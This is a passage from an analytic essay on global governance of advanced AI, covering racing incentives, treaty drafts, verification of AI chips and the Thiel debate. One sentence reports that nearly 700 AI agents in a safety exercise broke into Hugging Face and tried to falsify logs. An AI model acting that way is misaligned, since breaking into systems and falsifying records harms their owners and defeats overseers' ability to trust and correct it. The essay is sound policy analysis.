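which is less than 30 once *x* is above about 7 percent. A government that puts the risk at 10 percent is in a Stag Hunt, and would hold back if it trusted the other side to do so. One that puts it at 2 percent is still in a prisoner's dilemma. Experts fall on both sides of the line. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task.

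Governments could still start racing because each fears the other will. If the rival goes ahead and the risk is 10 percent, staying out is worth −10 and joining is worth 9 − 10 = −1, so joining looks better. But Rendall and colleagues expect competition to make developers careless. If a second competitor raised the risk to 20 percent, joining would be worth 8 − 20 = −12, so a government would do better to stay out even if its rival went ahead. The figures are invented, but they show why people who agree about how states behave can still disagree about racing.

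Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, and worry that American talk of a race may persuade it to start. China's public conduct is some evidence for their view, though a government with a secret programme would also avoid talking about it. They say that plans for an international agency or a research monopoly face some of the obstacles that have long hindered atomic control. They also ask whether states would accept the monitoring that a ban requires, and think better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware in the long run.

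They would rather have both countries work on safety and share their findings. No government gains if a rival loses control of its AI. The United States likewise stood to gain nothing from the theft of a Soviet warhead, so it told Moscow about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised launches. Sharing safety research would require much less of governments than a treaty, but it helps only if researchers find a solution and developers use it even when it slows them down.

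### Which plans would create a singleton?

| Proposal | Who decides | What it forbids | Who enforces it | Can a member leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agency | An international authority, with its design left open | Nothing outright, but large projects must pass inspection | The authority, after companies and states have begun voluntarily | Not addressed |
| MAGIC | The consortium, on behalf of its members | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP anywhere else | Member states, through cloud companies and chip controls | Depends on the founding treaty |
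| Compute-cap treaty | Member states, which meet at least yearly | Systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, and human-level AI of any size | Each state at home, until members create an agency | Yes, on six months' notice |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | The United States and China, each with a veto | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | Inspectors and sanctions, with force as a last resort | Yes, on a year's notice, but without its large chip clusters |
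| Open global investment | Company boards and the home government | Whatever the home government forbids | The home country's regulators and courts | Investors can sell their shares |

A singleton needs one decision-maker at the top that can defeat any threat to its supremacy. The agency OpenAI proposed would lack that power, since a country with an army could expel its inspectors. Miotti's proposed treaty is ordinary arms control. It sets a limit, leaves enforcement to national governments and lets countries withdraw.

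Scher and colleagues' draft is harder to classify. Between the United States and China it is arms control, because either could end it. Other countries would have much less freedom, since the Council could amend the agreement without their votes and members could attack them for breaking rules they had never accepted. The two powers would remain separate decision-makers at the top as long as each could leave, but if they stayed united permanently, they might together count as one "agency" in Bostrom's broad sense, at least over AI.

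MAGIC is the most likely of the five to produce a singleton, because it would build the technology while forbidding others to. At first its members could shut it down by withdrawing their money, chips and guards. But if it built a superintelligence it could control while everyone else obeyed the ban, whoever gave the system its instructions might be able to overrule every member state. In Bostrom's race, a project with a six-month lead needed an extremely fast takeoff to pull decisively ahead. MAGIC would not need a fast takeoff, because nobody else would have a programme.

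The bans only postpone this problem. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift theirs once certain conditions are met, including a globally monitored project that proceeds with caution. The world would then have to settle how the members could control a project that had become stronger than they were, a question MAGIC leaves open.

### From AI to a world government

None of these plans asks for a general world government, but their premises could support an argument for one:

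1. A superintelligence built anywhere could endanger everyone, so no country may opt out. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries alone would hold for perhaps a couple of years.
2. As training becomes cheaper, controlling a few hundred data centres will no longer be enough, and someone will have to watch researchers and ordinary computers in every country.
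3. Governments can leave treaties, and no treaty can make a great power obey.
4. Therefore only a permanent authority above all states, with the stronger force, could keep the world safe.

This closely follows the arguments that the atomic scientists made in 1945 and Morgenthau made in 1957. Among writers on AI, Goertzel came closest to the conclusion in 2011, when he said his AI Nanny would require a world government, "sort of". MacAskill and Moorhouse think stronger global governance of AI might lead to a single dominant authority, but they describe this partly as a danger.

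The recent plans stop at the third step for good reason. Washington and Beijing would have to consent to a world government, just as they would to a treaty, and it would require far more of them. Rabinowitch likewise put atomic controls first in the 1940s because a world government would take too long. An authority strong enough to disarm both countries would also be an obvious target for a dictator, and AI might let him keep control of it.

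A world government would also need to control any superintelligence it allowed. Rendall and colleagues quote Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who write that a superintelligence "would have the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". If that is roughly right, a monopoly on armed force would be little protection against it. The argument is strongest as a reason for a ban that nobody can leave. Such a ban would be a very powerful form of international control, but it would not require authority over borders, taxes or most other weapons.

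### How far the atomic comparison helps

Almost everyone who designs these institutions borrows from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is useful in nearly every industry, that private companies develop it, that software is hard to detect and that experts disagree about the danger. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps identify policies that are likely to fail, and makes ambitious plans respectable enough to discuss. The first two are good reasons to study it, but the third needs care because the Baruch Plan was a serious proposal and still failed.

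Zaidi and Dafoe draw two lessons for AI from the Baruch Plan. The first is that a shock can briefly make radical ideas acceptable. Between 1944 and 1951, officials seriously considered proposals they would normally have dismissed as naive. Anyone who wants an AI treaty therefore has a reason to draft it before a crisis, as Scher and colleagues have done. The second lesson is that secrecy can distort a government's own decisions and destroy the trust it needs abroad. For example, Groves's secret uranium figures persuaded officials that the American monopoly would last.

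Secrecy may not preserve a lead in AI. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz summarises, notes that Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its security. He infers that rivals would stay close behind a secret AI project, leaving its builders little time to make the system safe. This counts against MAGIC, which depends on one site keeping its discoveries secret for years.

Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compare the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed to preserve American dominance, and that the treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. On this view, China would see an American-led AI project much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan. Scher and colleagues'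 two vetoes would answer China's objection, but India or France might well raise the same one.

The United States and China are in one way better placed to negotiate than the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1946. The United States then had a monopoly to give up, and the Soviet Union had only promises to offer. Chinese AI models are now some months behind the best American ones, so each side has something to trade. But both governments in 1946 had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, while nobody has seen a superintelligence. A government that doubts the danger has little reason to accept foreign inspectors.

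The comparison with atomic control is weakest on the physical material to be controlled. AI chips resemble uranium, the scarce material on which atomic control depended, because few companies can make them and a leading model needs thousands. But the computing power needed for a given model has been falling by two thirds every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb did not fall at that rate.

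Nuclear history also complicates the case for sharing safety research. Jeffrey Ding, another scholar in the review, found that simple safety devices are easier to share than complex ones, which require close cooperation and trust because each side risks revealing secrets. A method for aligning a frontier AI system would probably be complex. In a model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues, safety work can also increase the danger by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. Neither finding makes sharing a bad idea, but both suggest that it would work better alongside some agreement about the speed of development.

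### Where the talks stood in December 2026

The United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but not to limit it. The two governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the Chinese one calls it an AI dialogue. Both statements promised a channel for reporting incidents.

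The channel could help keep each government from mistaking an AI incident for an attack by the other. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to falsify the logs. If something similar happened to a Chinese hospital, Beijing might think the United States had attacked it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

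On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later the US government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Scher and colleagues' plan requires the two countries to control chips together, but the United States was still using chip controls against China.

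Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Trump told the regional summit there that AI needed careful handling, but that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, Interfax-Ukraine reported (*Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*). The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This extends a 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons, but it is very hard for either side to check that the other is keeping such a promise.

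In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue between governments, neither of which can bind member states.

Scher and colleagues describe reaching their agreement in stages, starting with declarations and secure communication between Washington and Beijing and limiting training only in the third stage. The incident channel and the military promise belong to the first two stages. Trump and Xi had not resolved their disputes over AI chips but expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

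## 2023 to 2026: how much monitoring control of AI would require

Every plan for an international authority over AI depends on being able to find out who is breaking the rules. Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would have monitored everyone on Earth. Most researchers who study how to verify AI agreements want to monitor chips instead, which for now means monitoring a few factories, a larger number of data centers and the people who work in them. How long that would be enough depends on how quickly developers learn to build dangerous systems with fewer chips.

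### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on monitoring chips, partly because the other inputs to AI are harder to track. Electricity has too many other uses for inspectors to account for all of it, and code and data take up almost no space. AI chips are specialised and bulky by comparison, and a leading model needs thousands of them.

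New chips are the easiest to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and sale to a monitored building. Governments would block sales to anywhere else, and a factory that refused inspection would have to stop production. A secret factory for leading AI chips is not feasible today because it would be too large and complex.

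Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Its survey of large data centers located only 15 percent of the chips. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million chips would remain unaccounted for. If training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a million would be enough for ten to a hundred secret projects at once.

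Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. Its September ranking listed Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data center, at about 946 megawatts. Nobody could hide a site that size, but a rule-breaker could use a much smaller one.

The table uses the H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers treat as a standard unit. The last column assumes each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 percent of its maximum.

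| H100s at the site | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers on a small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hotel or hospital | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; everything fits in a 12-metre container | 9½ months |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | Nothing unusual | 5 years |

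Satellites work well only for finding large data centers. One program for recognising data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones. Electricity records are of limited help because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power all day. A government trying to hide a site might conceal 10,000 chips or more.

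The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in several treaty drafts is far too low to enforce by satellite. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Sixteen chips would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the rule makes sense. But they would pass 10²² FLOP, above which the draft requires approval, in about 18 days, so small violations would be very hard to prevent.

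Developers can also spread one training run over many sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) imagine a government that splits 100,000 chips among 20 buildings, each using about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if the split added 30 percent to the cost, a government could afford it. They conclude that inspectors should mainly track chips from the factory onwards and search for secret buildings as a supplement. This seems right, but it means the weakest part of the system is the chips that companies sold before any agreement.

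### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the owners use them for. In the system Baker and colleagues describe, owners declare their training runs, and inspectors check that the declarations are true and complete.

There are three technical ways to check what work AI chips are doing. A chip could run only approved system software and sign a record of its work with a secret key. Devices on the cables between chips could copy the traffic and compare it with the declared work. Or inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of a training run on computers that both sides trust, and use power meters to check whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity used. The inspectors' computers could return only a pass or a fail, so that an American company would not have to show its model to Chinese officials.

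Most of this equipment needs years of development. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors with physical access to the machines could often take its place in the meantime. They also suggest a cruder method in which owners connect small groups of chips to the outside world by very slow links. The links would carry enough data for a chatbot's answers but not enough for the groups to train a model together.

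A lower limit requires more precise accounting. A data center with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 700,000 of them, or 3.2 percent, so to rule one out, inspectors have to account for nearly 97 percent of the chips' time. A site the size of Colossus 2 could power about 946,000 H100s, and inspectors would have to account for 99.97 percent of their time. Baker and colleagues expect small workloads to fall within the power meters' margin of error, and they limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips for months.

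The other methods are protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, interviewing staff, and ordinary spying. These depend on people and need little new technology, though in a dictatorship whistleblowing has the same weakness as Szilard's plan for scientists to report secret weapons work.

Combining several monitoring methods makes a violation more likely to be caught, as repeating inspections did in the earlier arithmetic. But a government that wants to cheat will look for a gap that all the methods share. For example, even perfect checks on declared chips would not detect a violation at a site that inspectors do not know about.

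### How a fixed limit loses force

A fixed FLOP limit weakens as training methods improve. Suppose a model needs 1,000 units of computing today and better methods halve that amount every year. After five years it needs

1,000 / 2⁵ ≈ 31

units, so a limit of 100 that would have blocked the model at first no longer does.

The real rate is probably faster. Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. At that rate, the 1,000 units would shrink to about 7 in five years. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which gives a range of 0.1 to 55 units. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists the 8.4-month estimate alongside several others.

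Some newer estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, where Scher works, tracked the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing. It found that the computing needed fell 60-fold a year by a weighted average and 16-fold by the median. A similar comparison in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave a median of about 10-fold a year, but individual results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, and its authors consider the method unreliable.

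| Yearly fall in computing needed | 1,000 units after five years | Time until a 10,000-chip project needs 100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (assumed) | 31 | 6.6 years |
| 2.7-fold (halving every 8.4 months) | 7 | 4.7 years |
| 10-fold | 0.01 | 2 years |
| 16-fold | 0.001 | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 0.000001 | 1.1 years |

The last three rows are hard to believe over five years. Small new models may also learn from the output of larger ones, and a ban on larger models would remove that help. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that better methods help large training runs far more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over about a decade may have been only 20-fold, compared with Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold. The erosion might therefore slow as training runs shrink. But 10¹⁶ FLOP is a million times below even the lower limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, so this finding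 offers limited reassurance to anyone enforcing that limit.

The same paper attributes 72 percent of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to one design change, the switch to the transformer architecture that today's language models use. Progress that comes in jumps is harder to regulate than steady progress, because a limit might work for years and then fail within months of a discovery.

Better chips add to the problem. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. Combined with the 3-fold yearly fall in computing that Scher and colleagues assume, this cuts the electricity needed by a factor of 4.8 a year. A project that needs 10 megawatts, enough for satellites to notice, would need only 0.1 megawatts after

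log 100 / log 4.8 ≈ 2.9 years

### Does monitoring have to keep widening?

If a fixed level of ability is dangerous, monitoring would have to extend to smaller and smaller computing sites. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Below that size, inspectors would have to check offices and eventually homes. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects control through computing power to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. Such monitoring would be much closer to Bostrom's Panopticon than to nuclear inspections.

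Much of the disagreement about how far monitoring must reach is about which danger it is meant to address. Watching a few sites could be enough for a government that only wants to know whether its rival is ahead. Better methods also help whoever has the most chips, so the largest data centers will probably keep producing the strongest models. Watching only those sites would not be enough for a government that fears a cheap recipe for a pathogen, or a superintelligence that would be dangerous whoever built it.

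One reply is to lower the limits as methods improve, and Miotti built a yearly review into the 2023 treaty draft for this reason. But the proposals disagree on the starting limit. Four that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference that equals about six years of progress at 3-fold a year. Lower limits also require inspectors to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this hurts the search for hidden chips most, because inspectors can keep monitoring a registered chip however low the limit falls. If every new chip is registered immediately, inspectors have to find the hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. This is a good argument for starting a register early, even for governments that have not decided whether they want a ban.

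Restricting research addresses the cause of the problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance AI methods. If there are 20,000, officials would have to closely watch about one person in 400,000. Barnett points out that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may not open their classified laboratories to foreign inspectors. Restrictions on people also become less useful as AI systems do more of the research.

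Baker and colleagues think that no limit can hold indefinitely and that defences will eventually be necessary. In their view, monitoring the largest projects shows governments which abilities are coming, so they can repair software or stockpile vaccines before those abilities spread. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may be cheap to carry out and infeasible to defend against. Both can be right, because some dangers are harder to defend against than others. A company can send a software repair to millions of computers in days, but vaccines take much longer, and nobody knows what a defence against a hostile superintelligence would look like.

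A pause would also become harder to enforce even if methods stopped improving. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rivals that both keep installing chips, so a country that cheats later has more chips to do it with. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it cheated at the start, but only 5.7 months if it cheated two years later. The leader would then have less time to respond, so deterring the follower would take more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it were twice as expensive, the agreement would not be worth signing.

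These inputs are illustrative. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, while Epoch AI's 2.6-fold yearly growth implies a doubling time of nearly nine months, which would give the two countries more time. They could also limit chip production, but that would make the pause far more expensive for everyone who uses AI for harmless purposes.

### Models that nobody can recall

All these methods work best before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Barnett notes that a model may need only a few chips to run, even if it took many thousands to train. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to watch every small group of chips that could run it.

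They could not confirm that its owner had deleted it, either. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and the weights of the largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte. A one-gigabit internet connection can transfer that much in a little over two hours. A state that hands over a model may therefore have kept a copy, which it could not do with plutonium.

After a company publishes a model's weights, it doesn't know how many copies exist. It can stop offering the file, but it can't recall the copies or prevent people from training them further. Barnett classifies the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If the best downloadable models stay only months behind the best closed ones, an authority would have only months after a dangerous ability first appears before thousands of people could use it.

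Monitoring large sites would still have some value after that. Someone with 16 chips can run far fewer copies of a model than someone with 16,000, so inspectors could prevent a secret research programme with vast numbers of AI workers, but they could not stop one person from asking a downloaded model how to make a pathogen. Controlling the physical ingredients, such as made-to-order DNA, would be a more practical defence against that danger, as Bostrom suggested.

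### Cryptography and central control

Encryption prevents eavesdroppers from reading what people send, even if they are sending a model abroad or planning a revolt. This is one reason Bostrom named cryptography as a possible obstacle to a singleton. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

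Anthropic and OpenAI, which reported finding weaknesses in cryptography, did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Earlier that week, the US National Security Agency had called such discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) repeated a New York Times report that the agency had asked both companies to suspend this research.

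It is hard to tell from the announcement whether states will be able to read everyone's messages. Without knowing the algorithms, outsiders cannot tell which messages are at risk or how much an attack would cost. The newer "post-quantum" standards do not share the weaknesses, so people who switch to them should be protected again, but a government could still try to read old messages it had recorded. Governments can also bypass encryption by ordering a company to hand over its records, breaking into a phone, or pointing a camera at the screen.

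Weak cryptography could even make AI harder to control. A chip that reports its location or its work to inspectors signs the report with a secret key. A government that could forge the signature could make a chip in a hidden building appear to be in a monitored one. A discovery that helped a government read its own citizens' messages could therefore also help it deceive foreign inspectors about its chips. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that advanced AI might defeat even the cryptographic methods that inspectors trust most.

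## 2024 to 2026: opposition to global control of AI and the alternatives offered

One reason people oppose global control of AI is the amount of surveillance it might need. The investor Peter Thiel fears that global control would end in a world dictatorship. The US government thinks international bodies would hold back American companies and give China a say over them. Some researchers accept that AI could do great harm but would rather prepare societies to withstand it than put a single authority in charge.

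### Thiel: "Antichrist or Armageddon?"

Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. According to the National Catholic Reporter, he also gave $15 million to a group that backed J. D. Vance, now the US vice president, for the Senate in 2022. In a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024, Thiel argued that people should fear a single world state even more than the disasters it is supposed to prevent. He calls this state, or the person who would rule it, the Antichrist, after the false saviour of Christian prophecy. He allows that the word can mean a system as well as a person, so much of his argument does not depend on religious belief.

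Thiel starts from two novels, Vladimir Solovyov's *A Short Tale of the Antichrist* (1900) and Robert Hugh Benson's *Lord of the World* (1907). In each, a charming humanitarian comes to rule the world, but neither author convincingly explains how. Thiel calls this a plot hole and thinks nuclear weapons have filled it. Readers in 1900 had never feared a weapon that could end the world, but people now do, so, he said, "the Antichrist takes over by talking about Armageddon."

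The interviewer, Peter Robinson, showed a clip from the 1946 film *One World or None*, then read out a passage on effective global governance from Bostrom's 2019 paper. Thiel treated them as the same argument. His own case against it has four steps:

1. People come to believe that some technology may destroy everyone.
2. Only an authority above all states seems able to stop it. For AI, Thiel said, that authority would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".
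3. Frightened people accept powers they would otherwise refuse.
4. Nobody outside is left to check the authority or take in those who flee, so it becomes a tyranny.

He compared the result to "East Germany with no escape" and expected its taxes to be very high, an argument close to Somin's about competition and exit. He also denied that halting technology would be safe. In an economy that never grows, one person can gain only at another's expense, and he expected such a society to become nastier and more autocratic.

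Thiel thinks the film's title is a trap because it offers two choices and makes one sound good. If people asked "Antichrist or Armageddon?" instead, both would sound bad and they would look for a third way. He says people should worry about both dangers, but far more about the world state because he sees nobody else worrying about it.

Neglect is a good reason to study a danger, but it does not make the danger more likely. Thiel also exaggerates the neglect, since Kant, Orwell, Caplan and Bostrom himself warned of something similar.

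The third step is the most important, and the late 1940s are the best test of it. Most Americans told Gallup they favoured a world government, but the great powers kept their armies and their vetoes. Fear has helped to create international bodies, but so far only weak ones. Thiel could reply that a far worse scare, or one that AI companies and governments shared, might lead to a world government even though Hiroshima did not.

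### From the lectures to the quarrel with the Pope

Thiel developed the theory in four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* quotes him saying that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires", who "argue for world government to stop science". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that Thiel considers such people naive rather than wicked, and believes they are helping to build institutions that someone worse could take over.

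This is wrong about Bostrom on the main point. He rejects a general halt to invention, and by 2025 he wanted private companies to keep developing AI. The charge fits Yudkowsky better because his institute wants to ban work towards superintelligence, but its draft agreement would not restrict most other science.

In his lectures, Thiel called the United States both the most likely starting point for a one-world state and the centre of resistance to it. He said that an "Antichrist-like system" already exists, and that tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions are parts of it. Much of that system works because the United States dominates international banking, so it is a better example of domination by one state than of world government.

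Thiel then published the argument in *Voyages to the End of the World* (First Things, 2025), written with Sam Wolfe, a researcher at his investment firm. The essay traces the Antichrist through four works of fiction, beginning with Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*. In Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen*, a billionaire fakes an alien invasion that kills millions of people in New York, and the superpowers set up a world government in response. Thiel and Wolfe prefer Eiichiro Oda's manga *One Piece*, which begins eight centuries into the rule of a world government that suppresses old technology and orders the death of a scientist who reveals it. Their answer to "Antichrist or Armageddon?" is "Neither". They hope instead for "new miracles, new technologies, and strange new possibilities", which provides no guidance on handling a threat such as an engineered pathogen.

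Their second essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist", followed in July 2026. It suggests that the late Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times and suspected that the Swiss theologian Hans Küng was the Antichrist. Küng wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic. Letters from Leo's *Peter Thiel Accuses Benedict XVI’s Longtime Friend of Being the Antichrist* replies that Benedict met with Küng for four hours in 2005 and praised that common ethic. It adds that the essay relies so heavily on what Benedict left unsaid that no evidence could count against it.

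At a festival in Aspen on 30 June 2026, Thiel also said that Pope Leo XIV was in effect "working for the Chinese Communists" by calling for rules on AI. He argued that only the United States might follow such rules, because China's leaders would not listen. He was still making this argument in September, according to *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo’s call to regulate AI helps China* (Constantin, 2026).

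This complaint is hard to combine with the earlier one. If China ignores the rules, the United States may lose its lead by following them, but no world state has been created. If an authority could make China obey, the rules would no longer slow only one side, but Thiel would call that authority the Antichrist. He can consistently oppose both outcomes, but then he objects to any strict limit on AI, whether or not China obeys it.

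### Interests, and the distance from a treaty to a world state

Lichtenberg observes that Thiel's description of the Antichrist exactly matches the people who want to regulate him. Palantir sells surveillance and data analysis to governments, and Thiel has invested in dozens of AI companies that would gain from light regulation. Lichtenberg does not doubt that the theology is sincere. His stronger objection is that it ends discussion, because nobody can bargain over the details of a rule if its supporters are seen as serving the Antichrist.

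Thiel's argument can be sound even if he profits from it, and the danger of tyranny is real. His surveillance software business matters more because it points to something he leaves out, which is that a dictator of a single country also needs such software. Daniel Rober, a Catholic scholar interviewed by the National Catholic Reporter, thinks Thiel's attacks on the left help right-wing authoritarians.

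A larger weakness in the argument is that a treaty is far from a world state. Thiel and Wolfe write that the 1946 film presented world government as an immediate necessity, but the line they quote from it, "The United Nations must establish a worldwide control of atomic energy," calls for international control of only one technology. Few recent plans for AI go further. Thiel himself accepts some treaties. He told Robinson that trade agreements were worth negotiating, as long as the negotiators did not believe in free trade and held out for good terms.

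Suppose an AI treaty had a 5 percent chance of growing into a world government, and that government had a 25 percent chance of turning into a lasting totalitarian regime, which was Caplan's figure for a world with one country. The treaty would add

0.05 × 0.25 = 1.25 percent

to the risk of such a regime. Anyone who thinks that outcome as bad as extinction should still want the treaty if it lowers the risk of extinction by two percentage points. If the chance of growing into a world government were 50 percent, the added risk would be 12.5 percent and the treaty would look like a bad bargain. Thiel's case therefore needs evidence that limited bodies tend to become general governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency has shown no sign of it since the late 1950s.

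### What Washington and Beijing have said

The US government's position resembles Thiel's conclusion but does not rest on theology. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. The White House had given its reasons that July in *America's AI Action Plan*, complaining that the United Nations and other bodies had promoted burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Trump restated this settled policy in Shenzhen in November 2026, when he attacked "globalist" regulation.

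The same plan calls on other countries to adopt American export controls on chips, and suggests using tariffs against those that undermine them. The United States is therefore willing to control AI beyond its borders, and objects mainly to control by a body it does not lead. It also does not reject all international verification. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using AI to check compliance.

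China's official texts are more supportive of international institutions. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 supports talks within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered Shanghai as its headquarters. Both proposals stress national sovereignty and a larger voice for developing countries, and neither would require states to admit foreign inspectors. They would place few demands on China and, like Gromyko's 1946 proposal, would leave enforcement to national governments.

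Thiel is probably right that China would not accept strict limits just because a pope asked for them. But of the two governments, only the American one rejects global governance on principle, and nobody can tell how much China would concede until someone offers it an agreement that binds both countries.

### What Pope Leo asks for

Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching), in May 2026. It says AI "needs to be disarmed", a word he admits is strong, and calls for greater international regulation, according to NDTV's *Peter Thiel Brands Pope Leo XIV 'Chinese Communist Agent'*. On 30 October he told AI scientists that many of the necessary ethical principles are already known, but that the world lacks institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. Catholic World News also reported that he wanted humans to keep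 control of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force.

These are requests for rules and institutions, not for a world government. Treaties, a technical agency, a stronger United Nations or some of the plans for licensing AI could meet them. The requests barely address the questions that divided Baruch and Gromyko, such as who would inspect and who could punish.

Earlier popes went further. According to First Things' *The Pope and President Tangle*, John XXIII endorsed a global "public authority" and Benedict XVI called for a "true world political authority". But John wrote in 1963 that nations must create the authority by agreement, and Benedict wrote in 2009 that law must limit it and that it should leave to smaller bodies whatever they can do themselves. Benedict's support for a world authority is awkward for Thiel, who presents him as the pope who best understood the Antichrist.

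Thiel told Robinson that leaving decisions to smaller bodies is good in theory, but that once people treat climate change or nuclear weapons as absolute dangers, all the important decisions move to the top. Bostrom's argument about countries that refuse to monitor their own citizens partly supports his view.

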